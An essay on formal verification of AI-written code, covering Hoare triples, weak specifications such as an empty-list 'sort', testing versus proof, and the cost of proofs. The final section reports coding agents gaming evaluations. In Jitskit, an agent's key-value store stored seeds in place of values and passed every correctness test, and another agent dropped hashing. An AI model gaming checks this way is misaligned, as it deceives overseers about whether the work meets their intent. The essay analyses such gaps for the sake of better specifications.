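# Formal verification and the specification of intent in AI-assisted programming

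## What it means to prove a program correct

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021), a lecture at the Collège de France, traces the subject back to three articles: Alan Turing's of 1949 on checking a large routine, Robert Floyd's of 1967 and C. A. R. Hoare's of 1969. For decades afterward, the method stayed mostly inside research projects because, according to *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025), writing the proofs took doctoral-level training and enormous labor.

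Language models now write a large share of new code, and they can also write the proofs. As a result, two questions that used to occupy a few specialists now matter to anyone who depends on software. The first is whether code from a model needs a proof more or less than code from a person does. The second is how a program can do exactly what its specification requires and still fail to do what its author wanted. Both answers depend on what a proof establishes.

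### Preconditions and postconditions

C. A. R. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, described a program's job with two assertions about its variables. The precondition must hold before the program starts, and the postcondition must hold when it finishes. Programmers now write the claim as {P} C {Q}, a "Hoare triple": if P is true before the program C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterward. (Hoare's own notation put the braces around the program.)

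Hoare's worked example divides x by y using nothing but subtraction, and leaves a quotient q and a remainder r:

```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;  q := 1 + q
```

All the variables are non-negative integers, and there is no other precondition. The postcondition is that r < y and x = r + y × q, which is the usual check for long division.

To prove this for every x and y, one looks for a loop invariant, a statement that stays true however many times the loop runs. Here x = r + y × q works. It is true at the start, because r is x and q is 0. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, which leaves r + y × q unchanged. The loop stops only when r < y. The invariant and r < y together are the postcondition. Hoare's formal proof takes twelve lines, each justified by an axiom, a lemma or a rule of inference, and Hoare admitted that it was "excessively tedious".

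The proof in the example needs no precondition excluding y = 0, even though no remainder can be smaller than a divisor of 0. The proof still holds because the triple applies only to runs that finish, and when y is 0 the loop subtracts 0 forever. Hoare acknowledged this limit. Present-day tools usually require a proof of termination too, but the example shows that a true theorem about a program may cover less than a quick reading suggests.

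Under one of Hoare's rules, a program that establishes a postcondition also establishes everything that follows logically from it. This makes weak theorems easy to come by. For the division program, "r is smaller than y, or y is 0" is a theorem, and so is "r is a number".

The same kind of claim appears in much larger work. Leonardo de Moura created Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, reports an experiment by a colleague, Kim Morrison, in which Anthropic's Claude converted the widely used compression library zlib to Lean and then proved that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. The theorem had the precondition that the data be smaller than one gibibyte (1024³ bytes). It therefore establishes nothing about a two-gibibyte file, although the program may handle one correctly. De Moura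 calls the bound an artifact of how the model built its proof. A later version of the theorem, in a presentation by Lean (2026), instead requires the data to be no longer than a maximum output size that the caller chooses.

### Tests and proofs

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Programmers still test the way Hoare described. They try a reasonably wide variety of cases, find that the program works on them, and come to believe that it always will.

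A machine can sometimes test a program on every possible input. A program that takes two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible inputs. With two 64-bit numbers there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and testing them all at a billion per second would take something like 10²² years. If the input is a list or file of arbitrary length, there are infinitely many possibilities. This is why tests can typically show the presence of bugs and not their absence, an old observation that *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) repeats.

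A proof does not have to check inputs one by one, because it reasons about variables rather than particular values. The argument about the division program refers only to x and y, so it holds for every input that the precondition admits, provided the machine behaves as the axioms assume.

Testing keeps an advantage on that last condition, because a test runs the compiled program on an actual computer, while a proof concerns a mathematical description of the program. De Moura, a strong advocate of proof, calls the two complementary because testing gives confidence and proof gives a guarantee. De Moura also writes that "a proof cannot be gamed", because a program can be fitted to any fixed set of tests but not to all inputs. This is correct about the proof but may not be correct about the specification, as the sorting example below discusses.

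### Who checks the proof

Long proofs often contain mistakes, and a proof with a mistake guarantees nothing. People therefore use software to check proofs, and there are two main kinds.

A program verifier, such as Dafny or Verus, takes code annotated with preconditions and postconditions and tries to find the proof by itself. An example on Dafny's website computes the integer square root of N, which is the largest whole number r whose square does not exceed N. The program sets r to 0, then runs a loop that adds 1 to r as long as (r+1)² ≤ N. The postcondition is that r² ≤ N and N < (r+1)².

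Dafny turns the code and the postcondition into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a solver that automatically searches for a proof or a counterexample. Z3 fails to prove this program correct, even though the program and its specification are both right. It can prove N < (r+1)², because the loop stops only when that condition holds, but it can't prove r² ≤ N until the programmer adds it as a loop invariant. With that invariant, the proof succeeds. From the failure alone, the programmer could not tell whether the specification was wrong, the code was wrong, or the solver needed more information.

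With a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, the author supplies the proof, often using small programs called tactics to generate many of the steps. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step, however it was produced. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) traces this design to two early systems, Stanford LCF and Edinburgh LCF. The kernel de Moura has in mind is a few thousand lines long, short enough for a person to audit completely.

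The small kernel makes it reasonable to accept a proof from an author nobody trusts. Finding a proof can be hard, but checking a finished one is mechanical. Kleppmann points out that a language model's tendency to invent things does no harm here, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), a system in which a model searches for Lean proofs about code, relies on the same argument. People who doubt the kernel can run the proof through another one. Lean's presentation lists independent kernels in Rust and in Lean alongside the reference kernel in C++, and a false proof would have to pass all of them.

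Automated verifiers require trust in their solvers. Dafny's results depend on Z3 being right, and *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark that compares the tools on the same algorithms, describes Z3 as a massive system with a known history of bugs. A solver bug seems unlikely to make Z3 accept a particular wrong program by accident, but this is less reassuring when a model makes thousands of attempts against the same solver. Automated verifiers and interactive provers are also becoming less distinct. *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) mentions an interactive proof mode for Dafny, and both a Dafny-style verifier and solver-like tactics for Lean.

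In either kind of tool, the machine checks that the proof establishes the theorem as written. Somebody still had to write the theorem.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and the only postcondition they write is that the output is in order. Formally, for any two positions i < j in the output, the item at i is no larger than the item at j. There is no precondition, so the postcondition has to hold for every input list.

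Here is a program that meets it:

```
sort(xs) = []
```

Suppose the postcondition for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order. A function that ignores its input and returns the empty list satisfies this for every input, because breaking the postcondition would require two items in the wrong order and the empty list has no items. The proof takes one line, and the proof assistant's kernel correctly accepts it because the theorem is true. A single test on [3, 1, 2] would catch the problem, since the function returns [] instead of [1, 2, 3].

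Other incorrect programs satisfy the same vague postcondition. The University of Washington lecture slide *Another classic mis-specification* shows a program that overwrites an array of n items with the numbers 1 to n. Masaryk University's teaching page *postcondition ambiguity* shows a broken selection sort that finds the largest item and fills each position with that maximum plus the position's index. The Masaryk program also passes property-based tests, which generate many random inputs and check a stated property of each output. Proof therefore shares this weakness with any other check that relies on the vague postcondition.

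The missing condition is that the output holds the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Mathematicians call such an output a permutation of the input. Princeton's *Sort*, a chapter from a course on verified algorithms, defines a sorting function as correct if, for every list, the output is in order and is a permutation of the input.

The empty list now fails for every input except the empty list itself. The numbers 1 to n fail unless the input happened to contain exactly those numbers. "Each the same number of times" is there for a reason too: without it, a program could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. The permutation condition is not enough alone, since a program that returned its input untouched would satisfy it. (The course notes by Sullivan, in *Week 9*, suggest that returning the empty list would satisfy it, which is a slip in the English. The Lean definition printed below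 that sentence would reject the empty list.)

Every list of plain numbers has exactly one rearrangement that is in order, so a program that meets the two conditions must return the right answer. Insertion sort is a simple example. The notation h :: t means a list whose first item is h and whose remaining items are t. A helper function, `insert`, puts a number x into a list that is already in order. If that list is empty, the result is a list holding only x. If it is h :: t, `insert` compares x with h. When x ≤ h, it puts x at the front; otherwise, it keeps h first and inserts x into t in the same way. The main function, `sort`, leaves an empty list as it is. Given h :: t, it sorts t and then inserts h into the result.

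The proof needs two facts about `insert`. The first is that inserting x into an ordered list leaves it ordered. If x ≤ h, the first element, x goes in front, and the list stays ordered because h was already no larger than anything after it. Otherwise h stays in front, still no larger than anything after it, including x, and the same argument applies to inserting x into t, the rest of the list. The second fact is that `insert` adds x and keeps every existing element, which follows from the same two cases.

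The rest of the proof is by induction on the length of the list. Sorting the empty list gives the empty list, which is ordered and has the right items. If `sort t` is ordered and has the items of t, then `sort (h :: t)` inserts h into `sort t`. The first fact shows that the result is ordered, and the second shows that it has the items of h :: t. The proof therefore extends from the empty list to lists of one item, then two, and so on for every length. Sullivan gives the complete argument in Lean, and the kernel checks it.

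This mistake also occurs outside classrooms. Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for code with proofs. One specification was meant to describe sorting a list and removing duplicates. It required the output to be in order and, for every x, required x to be in the output exactly when x is in the input and occurs once in the output. A model wrote a program that returned the empty list, and Lean accepted the proof. An empty output meets the second requirement because "x is in the output" and "x occurs once in the output" are both false for every x. The specification allows any selection of the input's items, listed once each and in order. A comment in the task file gave an example with the expected output [0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123]. Running the program on that example would have revealed the error immediately.

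Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small random sample of the successful results by hand and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak. They did not count a trivial answer to a weak specification as cheating, which is fair, since the model had met the specification.

Even the two-part sorting specification omits properties that a user may want. When the items are records sorted by one field, such as customers by surname, several orders may be correct, and a user may want customers with equal surnames to stay in their original sequence. This property, called stability, needs a more complicated specification, according to a University of Washington slide. The two-part specification also doesn't limit running time. A program that tried every rearrangement until it found an ordered one would meet both conditions, but for twenty items it might have to try 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them.

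### Three gaps

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, a September paper from UC Berkeley, offer a scheme that separates the failure of the empty list from other failures that look similar. It has six parts. (P now stands for the program, not a precondition, and the "model" here is not a language model.)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the sorting example |
|---|---|---|
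| I, intent | What the people responsible want the running program to do, including what nobody wrote down | Put the customers in order, lose none of them, finish before the web page times out |
| R, requirements | The recorded statement of what the program must do | The output is in order and is a permutation of the input |
| M, environment model | The conditions that the check assumes | Lists of whole numbers of any size, on a machine that never runs out of memory |
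| W, world | The conditions in which the program will really run | One particular server and whatever data arrive |
| P, program | The code and its configuration | Insertion sort |
| E, evaluator | The procedure that accepts or rejects the program | Lean's kernel, checking a proof |

A developer or a coding agent (a language model that writes, runs and revises code over many steps) keeps changing P until E(P, R, M) = pass, while R, M and E stay fixed.

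The requirement gap is the difference between I and R. The programmer who wrote only "the output is in order" also wanted to keep the items but did not write that down, so an empty list met the requirement.

The model gap is the difference between M and W. For example, a computer's whole numbers usually have a largest value, unlike those in mathematics. Hoare's paper already listed three things a machine might do when a program adds one to that value: fail to produce a result, return the largest value again, or wrap around to zero. A proof that relies on one of these behaviors holds only on machines that share it. The same program can have both gaps, as in Krentsel and colleagues' example of a key-value store that passed every correctness test without storing the values it received.

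The evaluation gap exists when E accepts a program that violates R under conditions that M admits. Suppose R includes the permutation condition, but E is a test suite in which no list contains a repeated number. A sorting function that drops duplicates would pass, even though it violates R.

A sound proof closes the evaluation gap. Such a gap would require an execution admitted by M in which P violates R, but the theorem establishes that P satisfies R in every execution M admits, assuming that the kernel and everything else the proof takes on trust are correct. The theorem doesn't mention I or W, so no proof of it, however careful, can establish how P, R or M relates to either.

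De Moura argues that the work of proving still helps with the specification, because wrong assumptions show up as steps that nobody can prove. This seems right when a requirement is too strong or contradicts another, because the proof gets stuck and somebody has to find out why. But a requirement that is too weak makes the proof easier. Nothing about the one-line proof for the empty list would have alerted the programmer, except perhaps how short it was.

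Krentsel and colleagues go further and claim that in an open, changing world, nobody can generally certify that the requirement gap or the model gap is closed. They support this with reasoning and cases rather than measurement. People often cannot state what they want until they see a program get it wrong, and even a more detailed description of the world may leave something out. The researchers allow exceptions. For an 8-bit adder, the whole intent might be that the circuit output (x + y) mod 256 for every pair of inputs, under fixed rules of Boolean logic. R can state that exactly and M can list every case, so both gaps close for that one property. Timing, power consumption and behavior at high temperature would each need their own requirements and assumptions. The model gap also nearly vanishes in formal mathematics, since a theorem does not run on a server. The requirement gap can remain,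 because a mathematician or a machine may translate an informal conjecture into the wrong formal statement and then prove that statement instead.

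## Deciding whether AI-written code needs a proof

Most software has no proof of correctness. Whether a program should have one depends on how many serious faults it would otherwise contain, how many of those an easier method would catch, and how much work the proof takes. Language models have changed all three, so people who agree about what the models can do still disagree about whether AI-written code needs proof more or less than human-written code does.

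### Why the need might fall

Models write better code than they used to, and they can also review code, generate tests and search for bugs. If they can catch nearly every bug that matters with little effort, few remain for a proof to rule out.

In a property-based test, the programmer states a property that the code should have, such as "decoding an encoded file gives back the original", and a testing framework generates inputs in search of one that breaks it. Thinking of good properties used to be the programmer's job. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave that job to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude. The agent reads a Python module and its documentation, infers properties, and writes and runs tests for them in a framework called Hypothesis. It then has to decide whether a failed test means that the code or the test is wrong, and whether a passing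 test checked anything. In one run, a test passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that caught every error. The agent noticed this, removed the wrapper and found a bug.

A companion article, *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, reports that researchers ran the agent on more than 100 popular Python packages and collected 984 bug reports. They reviewed 50 by hand and found that 56% described real bugs, and 32% described real bugs that they would also report to the package's maintainers. The model then scored all the reports against a rubric. Among the top-scoring reports, 86% described real bugs and 81% described real bugs worth reporting. These results are for Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model.

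The researchers sent five of the bugs to maintainers. In one, a function in the numerical library NumPy that draws samples from the Wald distribution sometimes returned negative numbers. Samples from that distribution are always positive, a fact the model had learned. The model's suggested fix was wrong, and the researchers had to trace the error to a numerically unstable formula themselves. In another report, the agent had reasonably but wrongly inferred that a function computing the date of Easter should always return a Sunday. For some years it returned a different day, and the maintainers answered that this was intended because the function was using the Julian calendar.

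A property can also be too weak. To explain the method, Maaz and colleagues give a property-based test for a sorting function. The test checks only that no item in the output is larger than the next, so a function that always returns an empty list would pass.

Crashes are easier to search for than wrong answers, since a tool can recognize a crash without knowing what the program is for. Shop software that refunds the same order twice does not crash. Testers use the word "oracle" for whatever tells a right result from a wrong one, and there is no general-purpose oracle for bugs like the double refund, which break the program's own unwritten rules. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) compared four ways of using language models to find such logic bugs. The researchers tried to detect historical bugs and also looked for unknown ones, and the simplest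 methods worked best. This is encouraging for teams that can't build elaborate tooling, although a model that has to guess the rule can guess wrong.

Random testing becomes much stronger when there is an oracle, meaning a way to tell whether an output is correct. The standard technique for algorithms, which matklad (2026) recommends in *Finding Bugs*, is to write a second, slower version and compare the two. An older version of a widely used Rust library for regular expressions (text-search patterns) returned the wrong match for the pattern `.abb|b` in the text `zabb`, and one user's generic random tester had missed the bug because it lacked an oracle. matklad wrote a new random tester, which found a different bug in that version and then the known one. The demonstration is weak, as matklad admits, because the author knew what to look for.

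CyberScoop reports that in 2026 Anthropic used its Claude Mythos model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Reviewers examined 1,752 of those rated high or critical and confirmed over 90% as valid. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox that year, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. These numbers support both sides, since they show that bugs have become easy to find and that years of testing and review had missed a great many. A count of the bugs found doesn't show how many remain. The database SQLite has a very strong reputation for reliability, yet Antithesis, a testing company, describes a timing bug that had been in it since 2010 and that SQLite's developers have never managed to trigger in ordinary use.

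### Why the need might rise

Kleppmann made the opposite case in December 2025, and de Moura made a similar one in February 2026. They argue that models produce code faster than people can review it and that proofs are becoming easier to produce. Kleppmann would rather have the model prove its code correct than have people review it, and would prefer code proved this way to handwritten code. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, adds that when agents write the code, people understand their own programs less, and something else has to make up for that. Gavran also expects that once writing code is very fast, the remaining gains will come from making sure it is correct.

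Easier bug-finding doesn't remove this pressure, because somebody still has to deal with the bugs. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) identifies verifying, ranking and patching the findings as the bottleneck, and Keles (2026), in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, expects bug-finding to stay faster than bug-fixing. Attackers can use the same tools, so a flaw that would once have gone unnoticed for a decade is now more likely to be exploited. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), which reports proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, gives this greater risk as a reason to want proofs.

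Comparing the number of serious defects per thousand lines in code from models and in code from people doing similar work would settle much of the dispute. The 2026 figures above don't provide this comparison because they measure how well models find flaws in existing software, whoever wrote it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a more relevant case. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had a model formalize the company's software kit for building agents, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes fixing bugs and timing errors. This shows that the kit had faults, but comparing defect rates would also require the size of its code and a comparable program written by people. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, add that such a run finds bugs effectively but doesn't establish whether the code is correct.

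The volume of code may matter as much as its defect rate. A team that halves its defects per line but ships five times as many lines ships two and a half times as many defects.

The argument from rising need calls for caution because similar predictions have failed before. Researchers once reasoned that because bugs are common and any of them might bring down a system, much larger systems would require formal methods. Systems grew anyway. In *Software quality*, Cook (2018) recalls that Hoare himself later asked, "Why have twenty years of pessimistic predictions been falsified?" Cook found that the question still applied twenty years after that. Programmers evidently had other ways of making software good enough. But a proof now takes far less work to produce, which the earlier predictions did not anticipate.

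### The 1979 case against verification

In the best-known attack on program verification, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that verification was "bound to fail". The paper's tone still annoys people. In *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019), Lipton reports that a colleague of the editor reprinting the paper had objected to its tone. Gavran's essay reconsiders the paper's objections to verification in light of AI, and Aktagon's 2026 summary of the essay gives a verdict on six of them.

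De Millo and colleagues began with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Published proofs are often wrong. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-color conjecture was accepted for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. Mathematicians catch such errors because they read proofs, explain them to colleagues, find other proofs of the same result, generalize it and use it elsewhere. De Millo and colleagues argued that nobody would do this for the verification of a program, because it is very long and dull, so people would have to believe it blindly or not at all.

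A proof assistant's kernel partly answers this objection. Having many readers helps because any one of them might catch an invalid step, and a kernel checks every step. Gavran accepts that mathematical proof is a social process but doesn't see that as a reason to give up on verification, and Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, had already argued that the two are compatible. But readers also notice when a theorem isn't worth proving or fails to capture the idea behind it, which a kernel can't do.

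Two of the original three authors have not changed their minds. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open mathematical problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) responded in *The Industrialization of Noise* that solving problems without the human work of understanding them produces dead results, and that people have too little attention to sort through so many results. This complaint is serious for mathematics, where understanding is much of the point, but it has less force for a compression library, whose users mainly want to recover their files.

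The second objection, about specifications, was that what people want from a program is informal while the program is formal, so someone must translate one into the other by an informal step. AI does not resolve this objection, which is the requirement gap under another name. Gavran agrees that the translation is still unverified, though newer specification languages such as Quint let people explore edge cases interactively before they commit to a specification.

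De Millo and colleagues also argued that checking a program against its specification is informative only if the two were produced independently, and that in practice programmers change each to suit the other. Gavran thinks this objection was weak in 1979 and is weaker now, because a person decides which to change when the two conflict. That seems right as long as a person is deciding. But AI may have made the objection stronger when one model writes both from the same request, because a single misreading can end up in both and leave no conflict for anyone to resolve.

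Their fourth claim was that fully automatic verification was impossible. They imagined a programmer feeding 300 lines into an automatic verifier, coming back hours later, and always finding the answer "NOT VERIFIED". They cited theoretical results showing that some short statements have formal proofs too long for any possible computer. Those results still hold, but they concern the worst cases, and the theorems people want about useful programs are mostly not so hard. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* described how Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and completed the first computer-checked proof of that theorem. The objection no longer holds as a general claim, though any particular proof may still fail.

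De Millo and colleagues thought it would do harm if a verifier did print "VERIFIED", since designers who believe that a system cannot fail remove the redundancy that would have contained a failure. They called this the Titanic effect. Their example was Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, whose designers had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because verified programs should not have any. Gavran rejects the argument because it assumes the worst about engineers. That may be too quick, because Kleppmann looks forward to a time when nobody bothers to look at AI-generated code, much as nobody now looks at the machine code that a compiler produces. Compilers earned that trust over decades, and a programmer who has never read a program is badly placed to notice what its specification left out.

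Lack of understanding also causes practical problems. In an earlier version of the paper, from 1977, DeMillo and colleagues tell how Jim Morris put a fast text-searching algorithm, with a proof, into Berkeley's text editor. A system programmer who didn't understand the algorithm later replaced it with a much slower one.

The sixth objection was that real systems are nothing like textbook algorithms. The payroll of the French national railway had more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and another for downhill. By one estimate, more than half the code in a production system was user interface and error messages. Specifications could be as long as the systems themselves and change daily, and a one-line change might make the old verification worthless. Gavran grants that this remains partly true. AI helps with half of the problem, since a model can redo a proof after each change.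 As Lorica (2026) argues in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, after a conversation with de Moura, a proof can even speed up changes if the requirements stay fixed. Lorica cites the compression library in Lean. An agent can rewrite such a program for speed any number of times, provided that each version still satisfies the theorem. When the requirements themselves change every day, somebody still has to restate them every day, however easy the proofs become.

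Finally, De Millo and colleagues pointed out that engineers aim for reliability, not perfection. Bridges stand because engineers reuse good designs, check one another's work and spend money where it does the most good. Gavran calls this the paper's strongest point and thinks most of the verification community agrees. By this reasoning, whether code needs a proof depends on whether the proof is worth its cost.

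### What proofs have cost and what they bought

In 1979, nobody had verified a working system, a point De Millo and colleagues stressed. Researchers have since verified several, with great effort. seL4 is an operating system kernel, the innermost program that controls a computer's memory and hardware. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Kleppmann calculates that this is 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code. CompCert, a verified compiler for C, has proofs about eight times as long as its code. According to the newsletter *Computer Things*, automating line 14 of the Paris metro, an early public success, took six years, 115,000 lines in a formal notation called B, and two purpose-built compilers.

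When researchers tested C compilers on random programs, they found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in Clang, the two compilers that most programmers use. In CompCert, a largely verified compiler, they found two, both in its unverified parser. Keles, a testing researcher, cites these figures in *Test, don't (just) verify* (2025) and calls them a striking win for verification.

Keles nevertheless argues that proof should be one tool beside testing. A proof about a system requires a mathematical model of it, and some questions, such as how long a program actually takes to run, have no good model. Running time depends on caches, on how the processor predicts which instructions come next, and on which of many hardware configurations the program runs on. Proving that one program is faster than another on a given machine would be an enormous job, whereas running both in a benchmark settles the matter.

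Tests also help during a proof, when an agent is stuck and can't tell whether the theorem is false or just hard to prove. If a random test finds a counterexample, the theorem is false and the agent can stop looking for a proof. Keles notes that QuickChick, a property-based testing tool that people use for this purpose, is one of the most popular packages for Rocq.

A team can also combine proof and testing. In verification-guided development, the team writes a simple version of the program that is easy to reason about and proves it correct. It then writes a second version for speed, runs both on large numbers of random inputs and checks that they agree. The verified version serves as an oracle, supplying the correct output that tests for logic bugs otherwise lack. This doesn't guarantee that the fast version is correct, because random inputs can miss a disagreement, but the team doesn't have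 to prove anything about its most complicated code.

### A break-even calculation

Let p be the chance that, over the life of a program, a serious fault that tests missed does damage, and let L be the cost of that damage. Let s be the share of the expected loss that a proof would remove, and C the cost of the proof, including the work of writing the specification and keeping everything up to date. The proof pays for itself when

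p × L × s > C.

The figures below are invented for illustration, except for the "old cost" row, which uses seL4's figure of half a person-day per line, priced at $1,000 a day.

| | Payment library | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| p, chance of a serious fault that tests miss | 5% | 30% |
| L, cost of the fault | $20,000,000 | $5,000 |
| s, share of the loss a proof would remove | 60% | 20% |
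| Value of the proof, p × L × s | $600,000 | $300 |
| C, old cost | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C, with a model writing the proof | $150,000 | $5,000 |

The share s is below 100% because a proof covers only what the specification covers. For the payment library, a proof can rule out charging a customer twice or losing a cent to rounding, but it can't help if the company misread the tax rules or a bank's server behaves unexpectedly. Most faults on a web page involve appearance, wording, or differences between browsers, and few of these are easy to state formally.

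At the old price of $2.5 million, the payment library isn't worth proving, because the chance of a serious fault would have to exceed about 21% to justify the expense. At the new price, it only has to exceed 1.25%. The web page isn't worth proving at either price. Even if a fault were certain, the proof would save $1,000 and cost $5,000. Wayne (2019), in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, lists "website isn't airplane!!!" among the stock answers to the title question and calls them only sort of true, but that answer holds for this web page.

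The calculation also shows where the two sides of the debate differ. Better models weaken the case for proof by lowering p and strengthen it by lowering C. In this example C fell by a factor of about 17, so unless p falls by as much, proof gives more value per dollar than before. It could still lose money if p fell from 5% to 1%, because the proof would then be worth $120,000, which is less than its cost.

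Whether a developer buys a proof depends partly on who bears the cost of bugs, and Kleppmann observes that this is often the users rather than the developer. If the company behind the payment library would bear only a tenth of the $20 million, the proof is worth $60,000 to it and it won't buy one, even though its customers would benefit. Liability rules or a demanding customer could change that decision without any change in technology.

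Averaging over the whole library can also hide the best choice, which may be to prove only part of it. Suppose that p is 2%, so that proving the whole library is worth $240,000 and costs $150,000. Suppose also that 500 of its 5,000 lines move money, and that these lines account for two-thirds of the value and cost $40,000 to prove. Proving them gives the company $160,000 of value for $40,000. Proving the other 4,500 lines would add $80,000 of value for another $110,000, so the company should prove only the 500 that move money.

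### Choosing a method

Ordinary tests are enough when a fault does little harm, is easy to notice and is easy to reverse, as on most web pages. Tests are also worth having for all other code, even code that has a proof.

Property-based tests make sense once somebody can state a rule in a line or two, such as "decoding reverses encoding," "a balance never changes without a transaction," or "the fast version agrees with the slow one." In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of the testing tool Hypothesis says its main convenience is that it goes straight from a property to the code, without a full specification of the program. Property-based testing suits requirements that are still changing. It is also a sensible first step before any proof, because finding a counterexample in a minute can save days of trying to prove something false.

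Partial proof suits the parts of a program where a fault would be expensive, hard to reproduce or attractive to an attacker, and where the requirement is short and stable. Examples include code that moves money, access checks and code that reads files from strangers. Some of this proof takes almost no extra work. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) separates universal properties, which every program should have, from those particular to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". Safe use of memory is universal, and the Rust language enforces much of it by refusing to compile programs that break its rules, so nobody has to write a new specification for each program. People should spend their time on specifications for rules particular to one program, such as the one about voters.

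Full proof needs a specification that covers the whole program, stays stable for years and is much easier to understand than the code. Compilers, operating system kernels and cryptographic libraries come closest to meeting these requirements. L is large for them because many other programs depend on them, and their purpose changes slowly, so the company doesn't have to keep paying for new specifications. A billing system with 3,000 special cases doesn't meet the requirements, even when its faults are costly. For such a system, it is better to prove that the code follows a few rules that apply to every case, and to test the individual cases.

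Some requirements, such as adequate tests or clear error messages, fit none of these methods. Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, has the agent judge whether they are met and write an evidence file recording its reasons and the inputs it relied on. An automatic check then blocks any change for which the file is missing or the inputs are out of date. The check can't assess whether the reasons are good, but it forces the agent to reconsider them when those inputs change, and the file leaves a record that another agent or a person can dispute later.

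## How a program can follow its instructions and miss the intent

A key-value store is a simple database in which a client saves a value under a key and later uses the key to get the value back. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes Jitskit, a system in which coding agents build such stores from scratch, each for one machine and one pattern of use. The agents write a version, measure its speed, and use the measurements to write the next, for up to 50 rounds. In one run, the speed did not improve for about 12 rounds, then suddenly rose about sixfold. A reviewer surprised by the gain read the code and found a pseudo-random number generator in the part that reads values back.

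The standard YCSB benchmark computes each test value from its key and a small seed. The agent's store kept a 16-byte seed for each key instead of the value, and recomputed the value on each read. The bytes matched, so the store passed every correctness test. This could save a lot of memory. One example specification in the paper has 250 million values of 100 bytes each and a memory budget of 8 GB. The values would take up 25 GB, so most of them would have to go on disk, but the seeds would take up only 4 GB.

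Liu and colleagues chose key-value stores partly because correctness is easy to check: a read must return whatever the client last wrote. They expected this to prevent an agent from faking optimizations.

Krentsel and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Liu's, find both a requirement gap and a model gap here. The requirements did not state that the store must keep whatever data clients supply, and the benchmark used predictable values, though real clients' data may not be predictable. If the team had added the missing requirement but kept the benchmark, the same program would have passed again, because every test value could still be computed from a seed. If the team had only switched the benchmark to random values, this program would have failed, but a store that held the values in memory and lost them in a power cut could still have passed if no test cut the power.

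The requirement gap is more debatable than the model gap. The example specification that Liu and colleagues print requires a read to return the last value written. If that applies to every possible value, it already excludes the seed trick, because 16 bytes cannot encode every possible 100-byte value, and an attempt to prove the requirement for arbitrary values would have failed. But the proof would have succeeded if the environment model had included the benchmark's rule for generating values.

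In another run, on recorded traffic from a cache at Meta, the keys were whole numbers with few gaps between them. Stores normally use a hash function to turn any key into a storage position. The agent dropped the hash function and used the low-order bits of the key as the position, which was faster. With text keys or widely spaced numbers, two keys could land in the same position, and the store would silently return wrong data. Liu and colleagues count this as a hack. They add that if a customer's keys will always look like this, the team should write that into the specification, which would make the same code a legitimate optimization. The code alone is therefore not always enough to tell whether an agent has cheated.

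### Where requirement gaps come from

Krentsel and colleagues list four sources of a requirement gap: omission, ambiguity, conflict and change.

Omission is the most familiar way to miss the intent, as with the empty-list sorting function. Liu and colleagues found another example when they specified a memory budget of 8 GB. The agent's first workable store used 8.0 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the evaluation starting. Any experienced engineer would have left some room for buffers and the operating system, so nobody had thought to ask for it. When the team added a field for headroom, the same agent left about 15% free.

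People can interpret an ambiguous requirement in different ways. "Prioritize VIP traffic" may mean one thing to a company's networking team and another to its billing team. Vague wording also affects benchmarks for coding agents. SWE-bench gives agents real problem reports from open-source projects, and OpenAI screened out tasks whose descriptions were too vague or whose tests rejected valid fixes.

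Requirements conflict when a program can't satisfy all of them and nobody has decided which comes first. A strict limit on response time may be impossible to meet if the program also has to encrypt every request. An agent that has to deliver something will then choose which requirement to prioritize, perhaps without telling anyone.

A correct requirement can become wrong over time. A payroll program that computes overtime correctly stops doing so when the law changes, even if nobody touches the code.

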